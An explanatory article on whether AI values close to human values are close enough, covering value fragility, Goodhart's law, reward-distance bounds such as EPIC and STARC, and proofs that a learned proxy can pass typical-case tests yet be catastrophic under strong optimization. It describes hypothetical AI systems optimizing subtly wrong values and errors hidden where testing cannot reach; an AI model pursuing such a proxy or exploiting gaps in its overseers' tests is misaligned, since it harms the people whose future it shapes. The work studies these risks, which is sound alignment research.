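# How close to human values is close enough? Three measures of closeness and the argument that value is fragile

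## The claim that value is fragile, and three meanings of "close"

Value fragility is the claim that hard optimization for slightly wrong values would produce a future with almost nothing of worth in it. The claim matters for AI alignment, the effort to build artificial intelligence that pursues what people want, because it bears on how exact that effort has to be. If it is true, an AI that learned human values almost correctly, and then gained enough power to remake the world by them, could leave a future about as empty as one made by an AI that learned none of them. Otherwise, roughly right values may do nearly as well as perfect ones. People on both sides of the dispute talk about values that are "close" to the right ones, or only "slightly" off, but they often measure the distance differently.

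### The claim and the reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it inherits, reliably and in detail, human morals and metamorals (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). He had in mind readers who picture a galaxy full of creatures quite unlike us, absorbed in their own goals, and see no harm in it. He sees no harm in it either, but he thinks such a galaxy will come about only if whatever steers the future wants it. He thinks most goal systems would instead fill the universe with something dull. The stock example is an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips.

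Yudkowsky's example of a smaller error is a mind that has all of human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, as far out into space as it can reach.

Even a mind intelligent enough to run a galaxy would not notice the mistake, because it would lack the standard needed to recognize it as one. An efficient agent tries new options for as long as it expects to learn something useful, then settles on the best one it has found. On Yudkowsky's account, wanting a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave to humans, and most possible agents would lack it. The lost value would not come back, because no remaining agent would want it back.

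Yudkowsky gives two more cases of the same kind. One mind cares about the feeling of having made a discovery or found a lover, but not about whether the discovery or the lover is real. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them (Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible). He claims that losing any one of several values would by itself destroy all the value of the future, though he accepts that some other losses would not. This leaves open how many such values there are, and whether an error of degree, such as caring slightly too little about novelty, does the same damage as leaving a value out.

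Yudkowsky (2016) gives a later, more quantitative version in *Complexity of value*. He supposes that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes of data. An AI that has 950 of them may produce 0% of the possible value, rather than the 95% one might have hoped for. He lists this beside the thesis that human value is complex, meaning that no short description captures it, and the two are easy to confuse. Value could be complex without being fragile if each missing byte reduced the value produced by only about a thousandth.

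In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the lesson more generally: extreme optimization for a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that gives every situation a number for how good it is) tends to lead somewhere worthless or horrible. This applies to any two value systems that differ a little, and it implies that the best possible universe according to one will rank very low according to the other. If small differences are enough, Carlsmith suggests, then a universe optimized for one person's values may be as bad by many other people's values as one optimized by the paperclip-making AI would be.

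Fragility is about what happens once agents' values are settled and they start optimizing. Whether agents would come to agree if they thought for long enough is a separate question. Two people with different temperaments might arrive at exactly the same values after ideal reflection, in which case fragility could be true without harming either of them. Or they might still differ slightly but favour much the same futures, in which case fragility is false and their disagreement matters little. Carlsmith regards the hope that humans would converge on reflection as a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that has not been defended so far.

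Critics, including Katja Grace in 2019, reply that Yudkowsky's examples all leave a value out, which is the kind of mistake people make when they write values down as a list. They argue that a machine that learns from many examples makes a different kind of error, and that its values may be close enough to human values that people would recognise the resulting future as very good, if not the best.

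### True value, learned value and the optimizer

To tell whether the two sides disagree, we need a way to measure how close one set of values is to another. Let U (true value) be the function that scores how good each possible situation is by the standard that matters. For Yudkowsky that standard is human morality, but the mathematics is the same for any standard. Let V (learned value, also called the proxy) be the function that an AI system actually pursues and that its makers meant to approximate U. Both run from 0, the worst outcome imaginable, to 1, the best. Using a common scale is a substantive assumption, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit, and the difference between V and U in a given situation has no meaning until someone chooses a zero and a unit for each function.

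An optimizer is anything that makes situations with a high V more likely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define this precisely using a starting distribution over situations and a number k, the optimizing power. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. Raising k never lowers the average V. As k grows without limit, the probability that V is within any given distance of its maximum approaches 1. A maximizer, which goes straight to the situation with the highest V, meets these conditions. So does the gentler Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each situation x by e^(k·V(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

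D is the distribution of ordinary situations, those that arise without much steering or that made up the training data. O is the distribution of situations that the optimizer brings about. Optimization pressure is how far the optimizer moves outcomes from what is typical under D.

The quantity that people on both sides care about in the end is value lost, which technical papers call regret. It is the true value of the best available situation minus the true value of what the optimizer reaches, averaged over O where the optimizer may reach several things:

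value lost = maxₓ U(x) − Σₓ O(x) · U(x)

Here O(x) is the probability that the optimizer brings about x. For a maximizer the sum shrinks to the true value of one situation.

### Three measures of closeness

Uniform error is the largest gap between V and U over all possible situations, however unlikely or strange:

uniform error = maxₓ |V(x) − U(x)|

A small uniform error is a very strong property, because it covers situations that no one has seen and that may never arise. It is also hard to establish, because changing V in a single place can raise the error from almost zero to its maximum. Cross makes this point in an informal account of the same work, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (2026), and doubts that any training method could guarantee a small uniform error in practice.

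Typical-case error is the average gap over D:

typical-case error = Σₓ D(x) · |V(x) − U(x)|

Ordinary testing estimates this number by drawing situations from D, comparing the AI's verdict on each with the right one, and averaging the errors. Each situation counts only in proportion to its probability, so an enormous mistake about a rare one barely changes the average.

Error under optimization is the average gap over O:

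error under optimization = Σₓ O(x) · |V(x) − U(x)|

The formula differs from the one for typical-case error by a single letter, but the change matters greatly because O depends on V itself and on how strongly the system optimizes. Two systems with identical learned values can therefore have quite different errors under optimization if one is a stronger optimizer. O is also hard to sample in advance, because it consists of what a system more powerful than the one in the laboratory would do.

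An average can't exceed the largest value it averages, so if the uniform error is small, the other two are small as well. But typical-case error can be tiny while error under optimization is huge, and vice versa.

### A million plans

Suppose an AI has to choose among a million plans whose true values, given by U, range from 0 to 0.9. V equals U for every plan except one worthless plan, for which U = 0 and V = 1. All the plans are equally likely under D.

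The gap between V and U is 1 on the bad plan and 0 on the others, so the typical-case error is 1/1,000,000. A tester who checked ten thousand plans at random would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The uniform error is 1, the largest the scale allows. A maximizer takes the worthless plan because it has the highest V, while every other plan scores 0.9 at most. O puts all its probability on that plan, so the error under optimization is 1 and the value lost is 0.9, the full value of the best plan.

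What happens between no optimization and a maximizer is also worth working out. Let the true values lie evenly between 0 and 0.9, and let a Boltzmann optimizer start from D and gain power. The arithmetic gives these figures:

| Optimizing power k | Chance of the worthless plan (= error under optimization) | Average true value | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
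| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 11% | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.90 |

As optimization gets harder, the average true value climbs from 0.45 to nearly the maximum available by k = 50, so someone watching it would have little reason to stop. The average collapses only later, because the bad plan starts with odds of one in a million and scores only 0.1 higher than the best decent plan. The bad plan's probability relative to that plan grows like e^(0.1·k), which outweighs the much larger number of decent plans only when k is near 100. V and its typical-case error stay the same throughout the table.

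Cross and colleagues give a smaller example. Two trains approach a railway junction, and an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train makes a needless turn) and 0 (both turn and crash). The agent's values match on the three harmless settings, but it values the crash at 1.0. Uniform error is again 1, and a maximizer again loses 0.9. If all four settings are equally likely, the typical-case error is 0.25, which is 250,000 times as large as among the million plans. The same loss can therefore come with a large typical-case error or with one too small for any realistic test to catch. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so an error on only one of them could be that hard to catch even in an ordinary railway system.

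Both examples are contrived, because the single mistake sits exactly where it does the most harm. Cross concedes the same about the examples in the paper's proofs, which show that disastrous proxies exist and can pass a test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

Yudkowsky's mind without boredom seems to fit the same pattern, though nobody can put numbers on it. In ordinary life no one replays a single experience for ever, so a V that leaves out boredom might score most ordinary situations much as U does. But the endless replay scores near the top of V and near the bottom of U, and it is the outcome an optimizer of V pursues. His figure of 950 bytes out of 1,000 is harder to classify, because it measures how much of a description survives, and the fifty missing bytes might change the score of nearly every situation or of hardly any.

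### Goodhart's law

Economists described a similar problem well before anyone applied it to AI. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. The everyday version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimizes for the measure.

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the same four appear in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents. The causal mechanism arises when changing the measure fails to change the target, and the adversarial mechanism arises when other agents learn to game the measure. The other two need only an imperfect measure and a search for high scores.

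Regressional Goodhart is the mild form. Suppose a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less able than their height suggests. Selecting for height also selects for causes of height that have nothing to do with ability. The tallest candidates will still tend to be better than short ones. The team gets less ability than it expected, but in principle it can correct for the shortfall in advance.

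In extremal Goodhart, the relation between the measure and the goal breaks down at extreme values. Height predicts basketball ability over the range that coaches normally see, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, walked with leg braces. A search that goes far enough for high scores leaves the range in which the relation was observed and enters one where other factors determine the outcome. *Embedded Agency* explains that typical outputs avoid this problem, but optimizing too hard produces atypical ones. The change can also be abrupt as a system grows stronger, which makes it harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart. The table of a million plans shows this pattern, with a long rise followed by a sudden fall.

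The same may be true of moral views. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about reducing suffering. Both think we should relieve a person's pain. But Carlsmith notes that if they could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians would seek bliss and negative utilitarians would seek nothingness.

Carlsmith also explains how extremal Goodhart would support fragility. Suppose V and U go together among the situations within easy reach, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, and somewhere in that space the connection breaks. Knowing that a situation has the highest possible V is then no evidence about its U, and the best guess for its true value is that of a situation picked at random from the whole space. Most ways of arranging matter are worthless by human standards, so the guess is close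 to zero. (In the example of the million plans, the maximizer does worse than a random pick. It gets 0, while a random plan is worth 0.45 on average.) Carlsmith does not think the argument is airtight, since it needs a much fuller account of when and why the connection between V and U breaks. As it stands, it also sets no limit on how small a difference in values is enough, so it counts against other humans as readily as against machines.

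## Theory: small error on every situation

For uniform error, a few lines of algebra put a limit on how much value can be lost to an error of a given size. Carlsmith's argument has no such limit.

### Twice the largest error

Let a be the best available option by U, and let b be the option that a maximizer of V picks. The value lost is U(a) − U(b). Adding and subtracting V(a) and V(b) splits it into three parts:

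U(a) − U(b) = [U(a) − V(a)] + [V(a) − V(b)] + [V(b) − U(b)]

The opening bracket is V's underestimate of the best option, and the closing one is V's overestimate of the chosen option. The middle bracket can't be positive, because b has the highest V of all the options. Dropping it gives

value lost ≤ V's underestimate of a + V's overestimate of b

If the uniform error is at most ε, neither term can exceed ε, so the value lost is at most 2ε. With an ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a maximizer of V loses at most 0.02, and it can lose that much. Suppose a is worth 0.90, b is worth 0.88, and V gives both of them 0.89. The maximizer may then take b and lose 0.02.

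The bound doesn't depend on how many options there are or how hard the system optimizes. It is the same for a maximizer choosing among ten plans as for one choosing among all possible arrangements of a galaxy. An optimizer of limited power can lose more than 2ε, but only by falling short of V's maximum. So if "slightly wrong" means a small uniform error, value is not fragile in a single choice. Over many steps, however, the errors can add up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound, due to Singh and Yee, under which a 1% error in estimates of long-run value can grow to as much as 198% in the value of the resulting behaviour.

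The derivation uses V's errors at only two options, the best one and the one the maximizer chooses. Among the million plans, V is exactly right about the best plan and overrates the worthless one by 1, so the bound is 1. The actual loss is 0.9, because the middle bracket is −0.1. Errors elsewhere matter only if they change which option V ranks highest. If V gave 0 to every plan except the best one, the uniform error would be about 0.9 and the maximizer would still choose perfectly. A small uniform error therefore guarantees a small loss, but the loss can also be small when the uniform error is large.

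*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) uses a more lenient condition, for problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly and learns from the payoffs. The error at each option may be as large as a constant ε plus a fixed fraction ρ of the gap in value between that option and the best one. For a single choice, the same algebra then gives a loss of at most 2ε/(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04, although the error in V at a worthless option may be as large as 0.46 when the best is worth 0.9. The million plans violate even this condition, since V is too high by 1 for the worthless plan. Any such guarantee requires that no bad option outscore the good ones, and there may be very many bad options.

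### What counts as small

Stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change which choices it recommends, but it does change its distance from other functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that raw distance can therefore be very misleading. If we multiply the true values U of the million plans by 0.01, so that they run from 0 to 0.009, and set V = −U, the uniform error is only 0.018, but a maximizer of V picks the worst plan. The 2ε bound still holds, but it is useless because 0.036 is four times the whole range of U. Conversely, with the original values, V = 10U leads to perfect choices even though the gap is as large as 8.1.

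A common scale rules out such cases. In one of their models, Cross and colleagues create one by rescaling every value function so that its worst situation scores 0 and its best scores 1. The scale then depends on those extremes. If 0 stands for a universe of endless torture and 1 for the best possible universe, the futures that a given AI could bring about might all lie between 0.50 and 0.51. An ε of 0.01 would then allow the AI to choose the worst of them. So ε should be judged against the spread of true value among the options the AI can reach.

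Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to build this into their measures. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward for each transition, a move from one state of its environment to another. It learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards discounted. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for entering a state that is subtracted when the agent leaves. It then computes the correlation between the two reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones.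 Stretching or shifting a reward function doesn't change the correlation.

Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes the learned reward perfectly loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. K is the largest ratio between how often an optimal agent makes some transition and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The bound includes K because EPIC is an average over the coverage distribution. For the million plans under uniform coverage, K is a million. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that an optimal agent makes, no finite K exists and the bound no longer applies.

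Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function to make such measures fail. In their maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward equals the true one except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from random exploration, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half the 0.036 of a reward function learned by regression. Yet an agent trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward (higher is better), while one trained on the regression reward scored −5.5, nearly as good as the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 once the coverage distribution mixed random exploration with expert behaviour, because this mixture, unlike random exploration alone, reached the spot.

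Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the true reward, not on how much the agent's choices can change the outcome. If the reward is huge but the best and worst policies differ only slightly, a loss that is small compared with the reward may be most of what the agent could lose. They prove that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds the fraction of achievable value lost. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance between reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

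Their own family of distances, STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison), is defined for one particular environment. It removes more of the irrelevant differences, divides each reward function by its size and measures the gap between the results. For any STARC distance d, the value lost, as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies, is at most some constant times d, and for some pair of policies it is at least another constant times d. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if d is small. In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the value lost, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

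This is the strongest general result about closeness and value lost, but it doesn't determine how small d has to be, because the constants depend on the environment and on the version of STARC. In the example with a million plans, a version that averages over plans puts V about 0.000009 from U. The maximizer still loses all the value it could lose, so the constant for that version must be above 100,000. A version that takes the largest gap puts U and V 2 apart, the maximum possible. The theorems hold for both versions. The proofs also assume a finite number of states, and estimates in larger environments can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites.

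### The right values plus a small extra term

*On the fragility of values*, a forum post, treats a bound of the 2ε kind as a reason to think that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them. It begins with an example in which one value is left out. Let U have a hundred components, including friendship, love and autonomy, and let U equal the lowest of them, so that a good world has to do well on all of them. Suppose the makers of V forgot autonomy, so V equals the lowest of the other ninety-nine. A maximizer of V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so the world it makes is probably worth nothing by U.

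V's description is missing one item in a hundred, but as a function V is far from U. If autonomy is 0 and everything else is 1, V is 1 and U is 0. This gap would rarely show up in ordinary situations. Suppose that in such situations each component is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Autonomy is then the lowest component only one time in a hundred, and V equals U the rest of the time. The typical-case error is about 0.0001, which is less impressive than it sounds because U itself averages only about 0.01.

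The post then considers an AI whose learned function is U + W, where W is an unwanted extra term that can take any values between 0 and 1. The post claims that a maximizer of U + W does at most one unit worse, by U, than a maximizer of U. The two-option derivation confirms this, since the learned function never underestimates the best option and overestimates the chosen one by at most 1. The 2ε bound gives the same answer if we subtract ½ from the learned function, which changes none of its choices and reduces the uniform error to at most ½. If U can reach 1,000, the loss is at most 0.1% of that.

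The argument is correct, but as the post acknowledges, it requires one unit to be small relative to the range of U. If U itself runs from 0 to 1, W could outweigh any difference in U. A larger limitation is that the argument assumes the AI has the complete U and that the extra term is small in every situation. This amounts to assuming a small uniform error, which is not guaranteed for an AI that learned its values from examples. The argument doesn't count against Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, because that mind's uniform error is large. The forgotten autonomy term is also relevant to his example of 950 bytes out of 1,000, since it shows that a small omission from a description can make a very large change to the function.

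Some readers of the post disputed even its opening example. One said that V still looks much closer to U than a paperclip maximizer's values do. That is probably right over ordinary situations, but maximizing either V or paperclips would leave U at about zero. Another suggested that autonomy might come about anyway because it helps achieve the other ninety-nine values, much as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide without aiming to. The post's author replied that industry mass-produces only a few of all the molecules that could exist, so most things that nobody aims at don't get made. Some forgotten values could still be achieved as by-products, particularly those that are useful for getting other things, but someone would have to argue this for each value separately.

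### Why nobody can promise it

Cross accepts that a limit on uniform error would exclude the worst proxies. The 2ε bound shows how strict the limit has to be. If the best situation is worth 0.9 and the worst is worth 0, a maximizer of V can end up in the worst one only if the uniform error is at least 0.45. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the scale requires an error of 0.05 or less. These limits leave room for V to be noticeably wrong about many things without doing much damage.

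Cross argues that one local change to V can break any such limit, so training can't feasibly guarantee it. Testing by sampling doesn't help much. To have a 99% chance of finding the one bad plan in a million, a tester would have to check 990,000 of them, and a powerful AI could face far too many situations to check this way.

If V and U change only gradually, a check on one situation also gives information about its neighbours. Gleave and colleagues make this assumption to extend their bound to continuous environments. Without it, someone could change a reward function by any amount on a set of transitions so thin that sampling would never hit it, without changing the EPIC distance. Gradual change rules out infinitely thin errors, but in a world with many dimensions even a wide error can be nearly impossible to find. Suppose that 20 quantities, each running from 0 to 1, describe a situation,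 and that the gap between V and U can grow by at most 0.1 when no quantity moves by more than 0.01. A gap that rises to 1 and falls back to 0 can fit inside a cube with sides of 0.2, which fills about one part in a hundred trillion of the space. At a million random tests per second, hitting that cube once would take about three years on average.

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any method treating a reward model as a black box can make predictions only about transitions that occur during testing. They suggest applying interpretability methods, which study how a trained model arrives at its outputs, to one reward model, then using the EPIC bound to extend some assurance to others close to it. But that bound includes K, so the assurance would still be weak for transitions that the optimizer reaches much more often than they occur under the coverage distribution.

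## Theory: small error on typical situations

Developers who can't limit the uniform error can still test the AI on situations drawn from D and release it if it seldom errs. In Cross and colleagues' model of this procedure, researchers train an agent until its V passes a test of closeness to U, then let it optimize the world without further correction. They study when a V that passes can still be catastrophic in three cases: a finite world, a continuous world, and a V that counts all the right features but trades them off differently than U does.

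### The tests and the definition of catastrophe

In the finite world, the test limits how often V and U differ. If every situation is equally likely to come up, the chance that V(x) ≠ U(x) may be at most β. In the continuous world an exact match is too much to ask, so the test has a tolerance α:

P(|V(x) − U(x)| > α) < β, for x drawn from D

Passing either test also limits the typical-case error, even though both tests count errors instead of averaging them. Situations within the tolerance add at most α to the average, and the rest add at most β, because no gap can exceed 1. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the typical-case error is below 0.011. If a catastrophic V can pass however small α and β are, then a catastrophic V can also meet any positive limit on typical-case error.

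V is catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, the average true value falls to the lowest value U takes anywhere as optimizing power k grows without limit. V is η-catastrophic, a weaker condition, if the average true value always ends up at or below a chosen level η. A V that leads to such outcomes under only some optimizers meets neither definition. An optimizer may go directly to any of V's top-scoring situations, so in a finite world V is catastrophic exactly when all the situations it scores highest are among the worst by U.

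### A finite number of situations

Suppose U gives no situation the highest possible score, 1, and doesn't score them all equally. Then a catastrophic V can pass any test that allows it to disagree with U on one situation. To build V, copy U and change the score of one worst situation to 1. Every other score is below 1, so any optimizer of V will choose that situation. To exclude this V, a test would have to require V to equal U everywhere.

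No setting of the railway junction is perfect, so the V that is wrong only about the crash passes a test with β = 1/4. If a Boltzmann optimizer starts with all four settings equally likely, the chance of a crash rises from 25% to 53% at k = 5, 70% at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50. The average true value falls from 0.50 to 0.38, 0.26 and 0.006 at the same values of k.

This average declines from the start, whereas the average for the million plans rose for a long time before it collapsed. The crash is one of only four settings, so even weak optimization makes it noticeably more likely, and a trial run at low optimization power would expose the fault. Larger systems lose this advantage because each extra switch halves the error rate that the test can tolerate.

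The more perfect situations there are, the more errors a catastrophic V needs. If V leaves even one of them at 1, that situation is among V's top choices and some optimizer will choose it, so a catastrophic V has to score every perfect situation below 1. If U takes at least three different values, V also has to change at least one other score to put something terrible on top. Suppose 1,000 plans in a million were perfect. A catastrophic V would then need at least 1,001 errors, so a test that allowed V to disagree with U on at most 0.1% of plans would exclude every catastrophic V.

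This protection is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale stopping at 1, where a bad plan can tie with the perfect ones but never beat them. If the thousand best plans were worth 0.999 instead, one error would again be enough for a catastrophe. The definition of catastrophe also leaves out some dangerous cases. Suppose V is right about all thousand perfect plans but wrongly gives 1 to a single worthless one. This V isn't catastrophic, since most ways of choosing among its 1,001 top plans turn out well. A Boltzmann optimizer that started with all plans equally likely would end up with the worthless plan about one time in a thousand, but a maximizer that broke ties in favour of that plan would choose it every time.

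### A continuous world and the thin spike

The continuous world is an n-dimensional cube in which each coordinate runs from 0 to 1. The coordinates could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. U and V change without jumps, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. D can be any distribution with a density, so no single point has a positive probability. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such U and D, and for every α and β above 0, some V passes the test and is catastrophic. The proof builds V as follows.

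1. Choose a worst situation b, where U is 0, and any other situation a.
2. Copy U, but raise every score below λ to λ and lower every score above 1 − λ to 1 − λ, where λ is α/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. No score moves by more than α/2, so the test doesn't register these changes.
3. Put a spike at b. V is 1 at b itself and changes in a straight line to the copied score at a distance δ from b.
4. Put an upside-down spike at a, where V drops to 0. It does no harm, and V needs it only because V has to reach 0 somewhere.
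5. Shrink δ until D gives the two spikes together a probability below β. This is always possible when D has a density. V now passes the test.
6. Let an optimizer loose on V. Only b scores 1. Since U has no jumps, there is a small region around b in which U stays below any ε we like. Outside this region V never comes close to 1, so as k grows the probability of ending up there goes to 0. The average true value therefore ends at ε or below for every ε, and so it goes to 0.

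The second step is why perfect situations no longer offer any protection. In the continuous world, V can assign all of them slightly too low a value and stay within the tolerance, whereas in the finite world it had to be wrong about each one, and each error counted.

As a one-dimensional example, let U(x) = x, so that the worst situation is at 0 and the best at 1, and let D be uniform. Take α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. With a at 0.5, λ is 0.005 and a δ of 0.0003 is small enough, since the two spikes then cover only 0.09% of the line. The typical-case error is about 0.0003. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from D reaches an average true value of about 0.99 at k = 1,000, but only about 0.02 at k = 3,000.

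As with the million plans, the collapse comes late, here because the spike is so narrow and its tip scores only 0.005 more than the good situations near 1. A thinner spike would pass a stricter test, but an optimizer would need even more power to find it. The theorem covers only the limit as k goes to infinity, and gives no estimate of the power at which the danger begins. Cross and colleagues see the danger of overoptimization as a reason to study designs that limit it, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of typical options.

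Choosing the test situations deliberately helps only a little. Suppose U has a single worst situation and the researchers test V there. To pass, V must be nearly right in that situation, so it can't be fully catastrophic. But for any η above 0, some η-catastrophic V still passes, such as one with a spike right next to that situation.

### A limit on steepness

At the spike in the one-dimensional example, V falls by almost 1 over a distance of 0.0003, a slope of more than 3,000, while U has a slope of 1. A limit on steepness would rule out such a spike. With that limit, a small typical-case error might bound the largest gap, though the limit doesn't make errors easy to find, as the example with 20 quantities showed.

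Suppose V − U can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, where the distance between two situations is the largest difference in any one coordinate. By the 2ε bound, a V that leads a maximizer from a situation worth 1 to one worth 0 must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one of the two. If that situation is at the centre of the cube, the error is still at least 0.25 everywhere within a distance of 0.25, which is a smaller cube with sides of 0.5. In one dimension, this smaller cube covers half of all situations, and a handful of tests would find the error. In ten dimensions it covers about 0.1%. In a hundred dimensions it covers 0.5¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is far too little for random tests to hit.

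The same limit on steepness forces smaller errors over a wider area. In a hundred dimensions nearly every point is close to some face of the cube, and a random point is on average about 0.495 from the centre. If the bad situation is at the centre, the gap at a random point still averages about 0.005, which a tester who could measure values to within a few thousandths would notice. If the bad situation is in a corner, the gap can fall to zero within a distance of 0.5, and the whole error fits into 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the space. The same is possible with the bad situation at the centre if the limit on steepness is 2 instead of 1.

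If steepness is limited, a small enough typical-case error can prove that no large gap exists anywhere, even if the error is above zero. This is impossible without the limit. With a limit of 1 and a uniform D, an error below about 4 × 10⁻³³ would prove that no gap of 0.5 exists anywhere in the hundred-dimensional cube, but no experiment could measure an average so precisely.

Mathematicians who study how much a finite number of measurements reveals about a function have met the same obstacle. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) describes a "fooling function" that is zero at every measured point and elsewhere equals the distance to the nearest measured point. Its steepness never exceeds 1. If V − U were such a function, V would match U exactly in every checked situation. To be sure that the gap is nowhere above 0.05, a tester would have to check enough situations that every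 other one is within 0.05 of a checked one. Cubes with sides of 0.1 around the checked situations would then have to fill the whole space, which in a hundred dimensions takes at least 10¹⁰⁰ checks.

The average gap is much easier to estimate than the largest gap. Krieg and Ullrich explain that random sampling estimates an average with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of dimensions. For a gap between 0 and 1, ten thousand random checks typically give the average to within 0.01. Typical-case error is attractive to testers because they can measure it with relatively few checks however complex the world is, but they learn almost nothing about the largest gap from those checks.

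Stronger kinds of smoothness often don't help with the largest gap either. Krieg and Ullrich cite a proof about functions whose slopes, rates of change of slopes and so on are all at most 1. In a hundred dimensions, guaranteeing a smaller gap than guessing zero everywhere takes at least 2⁵⁰ measurements, about a million billion. The number needed still grows exponentially with the dimension when the measurements are chosen at random.

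They add that smoothness sometimes helps, but that assumptions about a function's structure often work better. If the gap between V and U depended on only two of the hundred coordinates, and the tester knew which two, a hundred checks would be enough instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Someone would still have to show that a trained V's errors have this kind of structure.

### Whether training would produce such a V

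Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural". They expect most natural V that pass a strict test to be well aligned, and point out that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the V that training might produce.

A simple example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the million plans have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and V gives a few randomly chosen plans a random score between 0 and 1 and scores the rest correctly. One wrong score has a 10% chance of beating 0.9. With ten wrong scores the chance that at least one does is 65%, and with 44 it is 99%, although the typical-case error is then only about 0.000014. When a wrong score wins, the chosen plan is a random one with an average true value of 0.45, so a maximizer loses half of the available value on average. The complete catastrophe described in the theorems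 remains rare, because the winning wrong score would have to belong to one of the very worst plans. If the wrong scores were never off by more than 0.05, the loss could not exceed 0.1.

Real training doesn't scatter errors like this. People often model it with a simplicity prior, a distribution that makes functions with short descriptions more likely. Defining the prior requires choosing a reference machine, a computer that can run any program. A function's probability is the chance that the machine outputs it when fed random bits, so functions with short programs are more likely. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post from the same project, explains that if even one catastrophic V passes the test, some choice of machine makes catastrophe almost certain and another makes it almost impossible, so assuming a simplicity prior isn't enough to determine how likely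 catastrophe is.

We can build such a machine from any ordinary one. If the first ten bits of its input are all zeros, the new machine runs the rest as a normal program. Otherwise it outputs the catastrophic V. It can still run every program, so it is a legitimate reference machine, but it outputs the catastrophic V with probability at least 1,023/1,024. If we replace that V with a harmless one that passes the test, the probability of catastrophe falls to at most about one in a thousand. By requiring more leading zeros, we can bring the first probability as close to 1, and the second as close to 0, as we like.

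The machine is contrived, but it isn't obvious what a natural one would imply. Naming one plan out of a million by its number takes about 20 bits, which makes an exception at that plan about a million times less likely. But the worst plan can also be described as the one U ranks lowest, and that description doesn't get longer as the number of plans grows. A program that already computes U therefore needs only a fixed amount of extra code to make an exception there.

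The choice of machine can matter a great deal for an agent that acts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Theorists usually play this choice down, since changing the machine alters the length of any description by at most a constant. In prediction, a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, because the data correct for the difference. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, favours the simple ones and plans accordingly. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that keeps AIXI on that policy as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't come too close to zero. The prior gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from the policy ends all future reward. AIXI therefore never departs from it, and never finds out that the belief is wrong. Similarly,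 a spike in V survives because the tests almost never reach it.

A reader of the follow-up post doubted that a simplicity prior suits learned values. The training data will be enormous, so the learned function may be about as complex as the data, and the reader thought it unsafe to assume otherwise when the result could be catastrophic.

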